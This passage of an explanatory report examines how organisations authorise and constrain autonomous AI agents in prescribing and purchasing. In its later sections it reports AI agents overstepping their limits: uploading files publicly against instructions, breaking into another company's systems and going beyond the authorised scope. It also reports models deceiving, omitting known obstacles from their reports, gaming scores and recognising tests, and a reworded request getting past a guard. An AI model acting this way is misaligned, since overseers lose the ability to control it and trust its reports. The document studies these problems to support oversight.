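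A clinic can re-test an updated agent without starting again. It could run the old and new versions on 3,000 archived requests and compare their decisions. If they differ in 2% of cases, a pharmacist has 60 to examine, and the old version's record still provides some evidence about the other 2,940. The clinic could then run the new version silently on current requests before it takes over, and keep the old one ready to restore. However, archived cases can't show how patients will answer if the new version asks different questions, and they may not include a drug or interaction that appeared last month.

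Self-optimising agents make this much harder. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that authority must remain justified by current evidence, and finds the problem more severe for agents that learn or modify themselves during use. If a clinic handles 200 renewals a day, collecting 3,000 reviews takes 15 days. An agent that rewrites its decision rule every week would always change the rule before the clinic had enough reviews to approve it. The clinic would have to hold back each change until it had passed the tests, so the agent could improve only as fast as the clinic could check it.

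## The case for keeping a person behind each consequential decision

If companies grant autonomy one task at a time, an agent with a good enough record may eventually act alone. Medical associations and some legal scholars object that a good record is not enough for some decisions. When someone's health or livelihood is at stake, they want a person to decide each case, not only to write the policy beforehand. One could ask the same for very large payments, though the argument is weaker.

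Supporters argue that individual cases contain facts no policy foresaw, that people deserve a decision-maker who can give reasons and answer questions, and that professionals cannot hand their duties to software. More accurate software would weaken some of these arguments much more than others, but supporters often don't distinguish between them.

### Is a renewal a new decision?

The clearest clinical version of the case came from the dispute over Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. "Each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making," they wrote, because the prescriber must adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Otherwise a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's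 *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, the family doctor Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds after six months that a patient's medical history has changed.

If the board is right, the agent in the earlier blood-pressure example makes a new medical decision each time, and the clinician's original prescription is only part of the evidence for that decision.

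The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of its licensing division and AI office replied that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that the AI must screen for side effects, interactions and allergies, check that the drug still works, and escalate complicated cases. The state therefore seems to accept that a renewal is a reassessment but to disagree about who can carry one out. Its point about physician approval holds only temporarily, because doctors would check just a random sample of renewals in the pilot's last phase.

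The American Medical Association (AMA) generally wants a physician to direct autonomous AI tools used in care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that even routine care requires "the ability to recognize when something isn't routine at all" (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). In June, AMA delegates voted to seek laws requiring autonomous tools, including those that prescribe, to work only at the direction of the treating physician (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). An existing AMA policy calls for a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions" (reprinted in Tyroch, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*). It defines that human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, so a clerk's approval would not be enough.

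The AMA's own advice to doctors complicates this position. In the AMA's 2025 fact sheet *Are yearly visits needed for renewing non-controlled medication prescriptions?*, a doctor renews a blood-pressure drug for 24 months although the patient's last visit and tests were 14 months earlier. The doctor orders new tests but doesn't make the patient wait for them. The AMA could answer that this doctor exercised judgement, and that another patient might need a visit first. But according to the same fact sheet, the average primary care doctor gets 10 to 25 refill requests a day and spends about 30 minutes on them, or 72 to 180 seconds each. In that time, a doctor may catch a bad combination of drugs but often won't learn about a new ulcer. The board seems to have described good practice rather than usual practice, and the realistic alternative to an agent is a doctor who has about two minutes for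 each request.

### Facts that nobody wrote into the policy

Suppose the patient in the blood-pressure example meets all the clinic's conditions for a renewal but mentions a rash. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, uses this case in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* to point out that a clinician would work out whether the drug caused the rash. An agent that checked only the clinic's conditions would send the prescription anyway. The clinic can add a question about rashes, but it may not anticipate other problems, such as a patient sharing tablets with a relative.

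*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes a general principle of this. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule drawn from data about many people may not fit a particular person.
2. When a decision can seriously harm someone, respect for that person's dignity requires deliberation that weighs their own circumstances.
3. The decision-maker must therefore rule out the possibility that the person is an exception before applying the rule, and must take more care when the risk of harm is greater.

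The standard does not require the decision-maker to be human. An agent could meet it by asking about new symptoms and following up on the answers, while a doctor who signed without reading would not. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) observes that fully automated decisions usually take in no further information about the person. That fairly describes software that scores a fixed set of data, but an agent built on a language model can read a complaint about a rash that no rule mentions, though testing is needed to show whether it responds well.

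Insisting on a person also makes patients wait. Utah officials say the pilot could prevent lapses in medication, particularly in rural areas with few clinicians. Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, adds that renewal requests sent by email are unpaid work for already overloaded prescribers, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. The earlier formula for when a review is worthwhile left out this harm. With *w* for the expected harm from waiting, it becomes

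p × d × H > c + w

Suppose review catches one dangerous renewal in 1,000, while one patient in 200 runs out of tablets waiting for it. Five patients then run out for every dangerous renewal caught. Even ignoring the doctor's time, review would do more good than harm only if a dangerous renewal were more than five times as bad as a gap in treatment. With a blood thinner, the wrong renewal can cause a bleed and a gap can allow a clot, so high stakes alone do not justify review. A clinic could keep review and still reduce *w*, for example by asking patients to request renewals a week early.

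### Somebody who can give reasons

In 2016 the Australian government replaced manual detection of welfare fraud with an automated scheme called Robodebt, which falsely accused people of fraud nearly half a million times. Better data might have prevented many of these accusations, but the accused also struggled to get a human to hear their side, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that courts and regulators made little use of an earlier version of the rule. The word "solely" also gives companies a reason to add a human signature and argue that the rule no longer applies.

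*The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decisions in advance, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision. Only exclusion puts a person behind every decision. A right to contest helps someone refused a loan, who knows there is something to contest, but it does little for a patient whose dangerous prescription was renewed, because the patient received what they asked for. But excluding machines needs a stronger justification. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) proposes that states reserve a task for humans when having a machine do it would risk violating human dignity, and it is hard to see how an ordinary refill meets that test.

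An abstract for an Oxford talk, published on OxTalks, considers three grounds for requiring that a human give the reasons for a decision: dignity, democratic values, and the wish to be judged by an agent that can grasp and explain moral reasons. The third argument is that a human should decide because people facing a serious decision deserve a decision-maker who can grasp and explain the moral reasons on each side, and software cannot grasp such reasons, however well it handles information about them.

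The second premise is the contested one. A language model can write a fluent justification that may not reflect how it reached its answer, but doctors and loan officers also rationalise decisions after making them. It seems easier to defend the narrower claim that a person can stake their reputation on a reason and be blamed if it was a bad one. According to the abstract, broader principles of justice may often achieve more than an individual right would.

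Scholars often call for *meaningful human control*, which here means that a person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) asks for it in credit, health care and employment, among other fields, partly because it holds that no algorithmic decision is free of values. Vendors could agree and reply that this is why people set the policy. Defenders of human control over each decision must then show that people cannot finish weighing the values in advance. In medicine, for example, one patient near the end of life may accept a higher risk of bleeding to avoid a stroke, while another with the same test results may want to stop taking tablets.

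This argument is harder to apply to large payments, because they put a company's money at risk rather than a person's dignity. A $2 million transfer may still deserve a person's approval, but mainly because a mistake would be expensive. But if an agent freezes payments to a small supplier, the supplier could reasonably ask somebody at the company to explain.

However, an explanation need not come from whoever made the decision. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, defend a right to explanation on the basis of trust between businesses and the people whose data they use. A company could respect that right by letting an AI agent decide and having a well-informed employee explain the decision afterwards.

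### Duties attached to a licence

The board also called refills a task "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". That legal restriction could easily change. Utah waived its own rules for the pilot, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Tyroch proposed that the AMA draft model legislation to stop medical boards from licensing AI. The delegates' published decisions in June included a study of such licences.

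The moral version of the argument is better. A doctor owes a duty to the patient as well as to the employer, and should refuse an instruction that would harm the patient. If a hospital adopts a bad policy, any doctor who has to apply it might refuse, but an agent built to comply will apply it to thousands of patients until a person changes it. Kephart and Chess's warning about errors in a system's goals applies here, since removing professionals from individual cases also removes people who might notice that the goals are wrong.

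Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank whose template underlies many of the licensing bills, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors have an interest in keeping work reserved for them. But if renewals by email are unpaid, as Mello says, doctors have little income to protect from this task, though they may worry about what companies will automate next. Their motives also don't change the medical risks to a patient, such as an ulcer.

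Utah's newer acne pilot shows how a clinician's responsibility for a prescription can become a formality. Nolla Health's AI chooses among eight topical medicines, and each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). After the first 100 patients, prescriptions go out before any physician reviews them. Acne creams carry little risk, but putting a clinician's name on a decision they did not make seems worse than openly saying that software made it.

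### When the person only signs

Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the Utah pilot, expects clinicians to approve whatever the AI recommends. That objection applies to any scheme that relies on a doctor's approval. An essay in Psyche claims that adding human review even to a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the motives for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would protect people's agency in other ways rather than rely on a human in the loop alone.

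Supporters can reply that a decision takes more than a rushed signature: the doctor must have the patient's record, enough time to read it and the freedom to refuse without a penalty. Perhaps the doctor should also record an opinion before seeing the agent's. But a doctor who does all this saves little time by using the agent, so a hospital could require it for only a short list of decisions. If the AMA's rule covered every refill, it would probably lead to the rushed signatures that its supporters object to.

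### What if the agent made fewer errors than doctors?

People also make mistakes and disagree with each other. This makes it hard to show that an agent is better, because the usual measure is how often it agrees with doctors. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians 99.2% of the time, but that figure doesn't show who was right when they differed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the Utah board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and asked for tests of whether the AI misses clinically significant problems.

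An average can also hide the patients who matter most to the argument from unforeseen facts. Imagine 10,000 renewals, of which 100 involve something unusual:

| | Errors in 9,900 ordinary cases | Errors in 100 unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 99 (1%) | 10 (10%) | 109 |
| Agent | 50 (about 0.5%) | 40 (40%) | 90 |

The agent makes fewer errors overall but four times as many in unusual cases, where errors may also be more harmful. There is good reason to keep doctors on those cases, provided that the clinic can identify them. If the agent made fewer errors in the unusual cases too, the argument from unforeseen facts would fail, because it depends on a prediction that the agent would make more mistakes than doctors. Much of the medical opposition rests on the same prediction. The college opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows them to be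 safe, although it also wants physician oversight to continue. Whyte says that AI practising alone must meet the same high standards as humans, and doubts that it can.

If an agent were safer than doctors, the argument from professional duty would hold only in part. A doctor's duty to the patient's health would be a reason to defer to the agent. Doctors would still have a duty to refuse a harmful policy, but a hospital could respect that duty by letting them stop an agent, without having them approve each prescription.

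The argument from reasons holds up best because it doesn't depend on error rates. But the claim belongs to the affected person, who may prefer the faster or safer decision. For a prescription refill, the argument supports letting the patient ask for a doctor, which the AMA's policy recommends and Utah's pilot already allows. It supports requiring a human decision mainly when an organisation takes something from a person against their will, such as a treatment or a welfare payment, and especially when that person is too ill or too poor to appeal.

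## Can a policy be written and enforced so that agents do what was meant?

Even people who want a doctor to approve every prescription would probably let software reorder dressings. Whatever an organisation delegates, the agent works from a policy written in advance. That policy may omit something its writers cared about, or the agent may not follow it. Omissions seem the harder problem, since software can enforce only written rules.

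### Objectives, constraints and permissions

A policy for an agent has up to three parts. The *objective* is what the agent should achieve or improve, such as a low cost of running the hospital pharmacy. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold however much the agent could gain by breaking it, such as a chance of running out of no more than 5%. A *permission* covers the actions the agent may take, such as ordering from approved suppliers. In symbols, the agent's task is to

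choose *a* from *A* to minimise C(*a*), subject to g(*a*) ≤ *b*

Here *A* is the set of permitted actions, C(*a*) is the expected cost of an action, g(*a*) is the constrained quantity (the chance of running out) and *b* is its limit (5%). An authority limit, such as a spending cap, helps define *A*.

An objective fails if it omits something that matters, because the agent will then give that thing up for a small gain elsewhere. If the pharmacy's costs include drugs but not nurses' time, an agent may save $20 by buying vials that take each nurse ten minutes longer to prepare.

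A constraint fails if the agent can satisfy its wording without doing what was intended. Suppose the hospital records a stock-out whenever the antibiotic shelf is empty. An agent could avoid a recorded stock-out by never releasing the last vial, which costs less than buying more. Constraints can also conflict. If the drug's price doubles, the agent may be unable to meet both the spending cap and the 5% limit, so the policy has to specify which takes priority or tell the agent to escalate.

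Permissions usually fail by allowing more than the people who wrote them foresaw. A manager who lets an agent edit supplier records so that it can correct addresses may also have let it change the bank account the hospital pays. A very narrow permission is safer but makes the agent escalate most of its work, and busy staff may respond by making the permission too broad.

The same aim can be written into any of the three parts, and the agent's behavior depends on which one is used. A hospital that wants to reduce waste could count each expired vial as a cost, allow ten expired vials a month, or forbid orders of more than 150 vials. If waste is a cost, the agent weighs every wasted vial against the risk of a shortage. If the limit is ten, the agent has no reason to avoid wasting the first ten but will let patients go without to avoid wasting an eleventh.

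### An order of 95 vials or 133

The newsvendor problem shows how much one omission can matter. In this standard exercise in inventory theory, a newspaper seller must decide each morning how many copies to buy. In the hospital version, a pharmacy orders a drug once a month and throws away whatever is left at the end. Demand is roughly normal, with a mean of 100 vials and a standard deviation of 20, and each vial treats one patient. Each unused vial costs the pharmacy $15, and each vial it is short costs it $10 in lost income.

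Let F(*q*) be the probability that demand is no more than *q* vials. If the pharmacy has ordered *q*, one more vial avoids a shortage with probability 1 − F(*q*) and goes to waste with probability F(*q*). It pays to keep adding vials until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

shortage cost × (1 − F(*q*)) = surplus cost × F(*q*)

Rearranging gives the rule for the best order:

F(*q*) = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

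With these costs, F(*q*) = 10 / 25 = 0.4, and the best order is about 95 vials. But the $10 shortage cost includes only the pharmacy's income. If the hospital adds $290 for the harm to a patient who goes untreated, the shortage cost becomes $300, F(*q*) rises to 300 / 315 = 0.95, and the best order is about 133 vials.

| Monthly average | Harm left out | Harm valued at $290 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 95 vials | 133 vials |
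| Chance of running out | 60% | 5% |
| Patients untreated | 10.7 | 0.4 |
| Vials wasted | 5.7 | 33.4 |
| Cost, ignoring harm | $193 | $505 |
| Cost, including harm | $3,304 | $625 |

The optimiser worked both times, and only the stated policy differed. If an agent with the first policy took over from a pharmacist who had been ordering 133 vials, it would cut the order to 95 and correctly report a saving of about 60%, but about ten more patients a month would go untreated.

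Someone has to choose the $290 value for the harm, since no formula can supply it, but the choice doesn't have to be exact. Valuing the harm at $100 gives an order of about 123, and valuing it at $1,000 gives about 144. Leaving the harm out changes the order much more than getting its value wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

A hospital that would rather not put a price on harm could instead limit the chance of running out to 5%. This also gives an order of 133, because the limit implies a price for a shortage. With a surplus cost of $15, a 95% target implies that a shortage costs $285, and a 99% target implies $1,485. The implied price changes with the surplus cost, even if the policy stays the same. If wasting a vial came to cost $150, the 95% target would still give an order of 133 but would imply a shortage cost of $2,850, whereas the policy that sets the shortage cost at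 $290 would cut the order to about 109. The hospital might reasonably want either result, but it should know which one its policy will produce.

### When spending stood in for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a well-known clinical case of a wrong objective that predates today's agents. US health systems used commercial software to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. They wanted to find the people with the greatest medical need. The software used each patient's predicted cost of care over the next year as a proxy for need, because insurers record spending and nobody records need directly.

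Obermeyer and colleagues compared the software's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large teaching hospital. The software automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less to treat than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

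The usual checks, such as an accuracy test or a rule against using race, would have missed this because the software predicted spending about equally well for both groups and did not use race as an input. Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected only a small part of the bias. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the software's target from spending to a combination of health and spending, the measured bias fell by 84%.

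The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also checked blood pressure, diabetes tests and other measurements, and found a similar pattern. A hospital could use the same method before it gives an agent an objective. It would take a sample of patients, measure what it cares about as directly as possible, and check which patients would be worse off if the agent optimised the proxy. Designers of software that learns to treat sepsis face the same problem when they decide which outcomes to reward.

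The software in this study only ranked patients. A self-optimising agent with the same objective could also change the invitations, appointment times and threshold in ways that lower spending.

### How a written rule becomes a refused order

Once people have settled what they want, they still have to get software to enforce it. *Policy-as-code* is the practice of writing rules in a form that software can check automatically. Take the sentence "Purchasing agents may order medicines from approved suppliers, and a buyer must approve any order above $5,000." Enforcing it takes several steps:

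1. The hospital settles what the sentence leaves open, such as whether the $5,000 includes delivery and who counts as a buyer at night.
2. A programmer turns it into conditions: if the supplier is not on the list, refuse; if the total exceeds $5,000, hold the order for a buyer; otherwise, allow it.
3. Before the agent starts planning, software blocks requests that fall outside the agent's job.
4. When the agent tries to place an order, software reads the actual supplier and amount and applies the conditions.
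5. Before the agent reports back, software removes anything the reader may not see, such as another supplier's confidential price.
6. The purchasing system checks the rights attached to the agent's own account and refuses whatever they do not cover.

The sixth step matters most for hard limits. It still works if the earlier checks miss something or the agent reaches the purchasing system by another route, as long as the agent isn't using a manager's login.

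*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes checks of this kind for CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. Only two of CUGA's five kinds of policy can stop an action.

| CUGA policy | When it applies | What it does | Can it stop an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | Before planning | Ends a forbidden request | Yes |
| Playbook | During planning | Adds step-by-step instructions to the agent's prompt | No |
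| Tool Guide | Before tool use | Adds advice and warnings to the descriptions of tools | No |
| Tool Approval | After the agent writes its code, before the code runs | Pauses until a person approves | Yes |
| Output Formatter | Before the final answer | Puts the answer into a required form | No |

In IBM's demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and the Intent Guard blocks the request before it reaches the agent. A hypothetical attacker then rewords the request and gets past the guard. The agent writes code to delete a database, but Tool Approval pauses it. Tool Approval is harder to evade because it checks the agent's code for named tools, whereas the Intent Guard compares the user's wording with keywords and example phrases. However, an administrator can make approvals automatic, which would remove the person from this last check.

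### What IBM's tests measured

Shlomov and colleagues ran CUGA with and without its policies on 27 insurance customer-service tasks and 26 back-office tasks, using three language models. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed correctly.

| Model | Insurance tasks, without → with policies | Back-office tasks, without → with policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% → 100% | 49.2% → 82.3% |
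| GPT-4.1 | 70% → 96% | 28.5% → 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% → 96% | 50.0% → 68.5% |

These are large gains, and writing down how the work is done may often be the cheapest way to improve an agent. With its policies, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets of tasks. The policies also increased the amount of text the models processed by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.3.

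But the scores measure completed tasks, and a company that wants to know whether limits hold needs to know how many violations were stopped. In a separate experiment on the back-office tasks, the researchers added five policies in stages, and average success rose from 46% to 78%. The paper's appendix lists four of the policies as Playbooks and one as a Tool Guide, so all five were guidance that the model could ignore. One told the agent to divide when a user asks for an average. Without it, the agent answered 2,913 when asked how many candidates the company usually gets for a job; the right answer was about 73. This advice is useful, but it doesn't concern what the agent is authorized to do. Each policy also targeted failures on the same 26 tasks used to measure the gain, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

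In one of the remaining failures, a policy required the agent to decline questions that its tools could not answer, but the wording of one question did not trigger the policy, and the agent called a faulty tool instead. A spending cap that relied on matching words in this way could fail to apply to an unusually worded request.

A better test of enforcement would give agents tasks that tempt them to break rules. Testers would count the forbidden actions agents attempted, the share of these the checks stopped, and the legitimate actions the checks blocked.

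### Refusing whatever no rule allows

CUGA's policies apply when something triggers them; otherwise, the agent carries on. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose the opposite default. Their company, SuperAgentX AI, is a vendor, and the paper is mainly a design. In UPA, each request to act states who is acting, the action, the thing acted on and the circumstances. An engine outside the agent finds every rule that matches and applies them in a fixed order:

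deny > require a person's approval > allow > deny by default

The engine refuses a request if any matching rule denies it, even if other rules allow it. It also refuses a request that no rule matches.

Raghav and colleagues would let a bank's fraud agent temporarily hold a high-risk transaction but require a fraud officer's approval to reject it or block the account. At a gas terminal, an agent could immediately stop a transfer after a confirmed leak, but only a control-room supervisor could approve restarting it. These rules, like the grid described earlier, are based on severity and reversibility.

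Refusing by default is safer for payments, but it brings back a weakness of scripted software, because in an unforeseen situation there may be no rule that allows the agent's proposed action. Letting denials override permissions can also be dangerous. If one rule forbids orders from suppliers whose contracts have lapsed and another allows emergency orders of antidotes, the hospital could fail to get an antidote on a night when only a lapsed supplier has it. Raghav and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete method of proving that a set of rules has no conflicts.

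The engine passed all nine of their basic tests, such as whether a denial overrides a permission. On 1,400 scenarios they wrote, it made the expected decision 94.1% of the time, which leaves about 83 wrong decisions. A wrong permission matters far more than a wrong refusal, because it may let money leave the company rather than just delay work. The engine is also fast, with a median decision time of about three milliseconds with 1,000 rules, although also running a tool that finds and hides personal data took more than two seconds.

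The weaker part of the design is the step before the engine, where a language model turns a request in ordinary language into a named action and resource. The paper reports one worked example, a request to read customer data. If the model labelled a request to export the whole customer list as a "read", a working engine would still apply the wrong rule. Raghav and colleagues say that a larger test is needed. It would be safer to check the command that the agent sends to the database, as CUGA does when it scans the agent's code.

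### What these checks cannot judge

A check only compares values in a record, so it can give the wrong result when the record is wrong. The gas terminal's rule requires the record to show both a detected leak and a validated sensor before the agent stops a transfer. If a faulty program has marked a broken sensor as validated, and that sensor reports a leak that isn't there, the agent will stop the transfer unnecessarily. Similarly, a rule that a patient's kidney test must be less than a year old can be satisfied by another patient's recent test that a laboratory filed under the wrong name.

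A permission check also cannot establish that an action makes sense. An order for an antibiotic may go to an approved supplier and fall under the cap even though the ward stopped using the drug last week. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have passed every permission check, since it did only what its buyers allowed. Raghav and colleagues concede that their engine cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has put into a policy.

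Some requirements are also hard to word exactly, because nobody can list every case in which a prescription is "clinically appropriate" or a purchase is "urgent". *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) suggests using fixed rules for explicit prohibitions and a language model for ambiguous cases. It also suggests recording each agent's objectives, constraints and permissions before it starts work, so that reviewers can later compare what it did with what it was told. The paper illustrates the framework with an email agent but does not test it.

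A model that judges ambiguous cases can make mistakes, so it should have a limited role. In the email example, a language model reads the activity log to decide whether the agent has drafted an email yet, which determines when a person must approve it. A line of ordinary code could check for the draft more reliably. Where no exact test exists, a hospital could let the model refuse or escalate a prescription, but never permit something that a fixed rule forbids.

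### Limits that are only instructions

Many limits exist only as sentences in an agent's instructions, as in CUGA's Playbooks, and agents do not always follow them. In April 2026, OpenAI told a group of agents to complete a workbook using only local files. The agents had trouble sharing files with each other, so one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The agent was trying to finish the task, and the instruction was the only safeguard against the upload.

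On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). She also said there was a problem with how the model described its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

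Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A company that wants agents to run its operations faces the same trade-off. If the purchasing system refuses a $6,000 order, a less persistent agent escalates it, while a more persistent one looks for another way to buy the goods. The company wants persistence, but persistence also makes a limit in the instructions unreliable.

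Test results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra conflict. OpenAI based one test on a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra strayed more often than its predecessors in simulations, including by launching cyberattacks spontaneously. The results may both be right, because a model can learn to respect limits in one kind of situation and still ignore them in another. A good score on a developer's test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will respect its limits in a hospital's purchasing system.

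OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is unclear how far the new model fixes the problems that held back GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust. A company should therefore check compliance in the records of its own purchasing or prescribing system rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did.

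How often an agent breaks the rules to get a high score, instead of doing the task, depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. If the lowest rate carried over to ordinary work, an agent that handles 200 tasks a day would still cheat once or twice a day. The rates may well not carry over, because testers choose scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, and so few scenarios cannot cover much of what a business does.

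OpenAI uses technical restrictions as well as instructions to contain its own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company explains that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it tests the closed environment by having strong models try to break out.

A hospital can do something similar on a smaller scale by enforcing the spending cap in the purchasing system, blocking the agent's access to outside websites it doesn't need, and having someone try to bypass both controls before the agent starts work. Some requirements will still exist only as instructions, such as choosing the supplier whose vials the nurses find easiest to use. The hospital should delegate such choices only where it can tolerate the agent getting them wrong.

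## Do self-optimising clinical pathways help patients?

An agent can obey every limit in its policy and still leave patients no better off. Clinical trials are needed to show whether patients benefit, and most have tested software more limited than the phrase "self-optimising pathway" suggests. Some systems only learned from old records, while others advised a clinician or adjusted one drug under a rule that a doctor had chosen. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* concludes that no current medical agent fully reaches its top level of autonomy, so there is little reason to expect trials of more autonomous systems.

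### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule. They trained their "AI Clinician" on records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on records of about 79,000 more from a separate US database, without using it to treat any of these patients.

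The design has three parts:

- The *state* describes the patient. The researchers took 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and kidney function, for every four-hour period and sorted the results into 750 groups of similar patients.
- The *action* is the treatment for those four hours. Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor give 25 possible actions.
- The *reward* is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

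From the records, the software estimates how often each action moves a patient from one state to another. It then works backwards from survival and death to give each action in each state a value:

Q(s, a) = γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and γ, set at 0.99, slightly discounts later outcomes. The learned decision rule picks the action with the highest value. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations.

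That last result isn't proof, because doctors may have strayed furthest from the recommended doses with patients who were already dying. Doctors also act on things that the records omit, such as how a patient looks. If they hold back fluid from people with weak hearts and the database records that weakness poorly, the software may mistake a difference that existed before treatment for an effect of the fluid.

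The reward is also the same for a survivor who needs dialysis for life as for one who goes home healthy, so a rule that prevented kidney failure without changing survival would not score any higher.

### Why ten decisions can leave almost no evidence

Estimating how a new rule would perform from records of decisions made under an old one is called *off-policy evaluation*. A common method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new rule would have chosen. Each patient's *importance weight* is a product over all the treatment steps:

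w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_clinicians(aₜ | sₜ)

Each fraction is the probability that the new rule would choose the action the patient received, divided by the probability that clinicians would choose it. Averaging the patients' outcomes with these weights estimates what would have happened under the new rule, provided the records contain everything relevant that influenced the clinicians.

Multiplying the ratios across steps can give a few patients very large weights. If each ratio is 2, ten steps give one patient a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is slightly more than the combined weight of 999 other patients with a weight of 1 each. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much information remains, is (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is about 4, so a hospital with a thousand records could have only the statistical precision of four.

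A ratio of 2 arises when the new rule always recommends a dose that clinicians choose half the time. If that happens at all ten steps, about one patient in 1,024 received the recommended treatment throughout, and the rest get a weight of zero. Out of 17,000 admissions, about 17 would still count towards the estimate. The AI Clinician's records covered up to three days of treatment, or 18 steps. Komorowski and colleagues used a version of the method that rescales the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't increase the number of patients who received the recommended treatment throughout.

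*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns about hidden influences on doctors' choices and the small number of patients whose treatment matches a new rule. Komorowski is a co-author, so this is not a hostile criticism. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) were harsher. They examined the doses the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients and questioned whether those doses made clinical sense, a problem that a good average result can easily hide.

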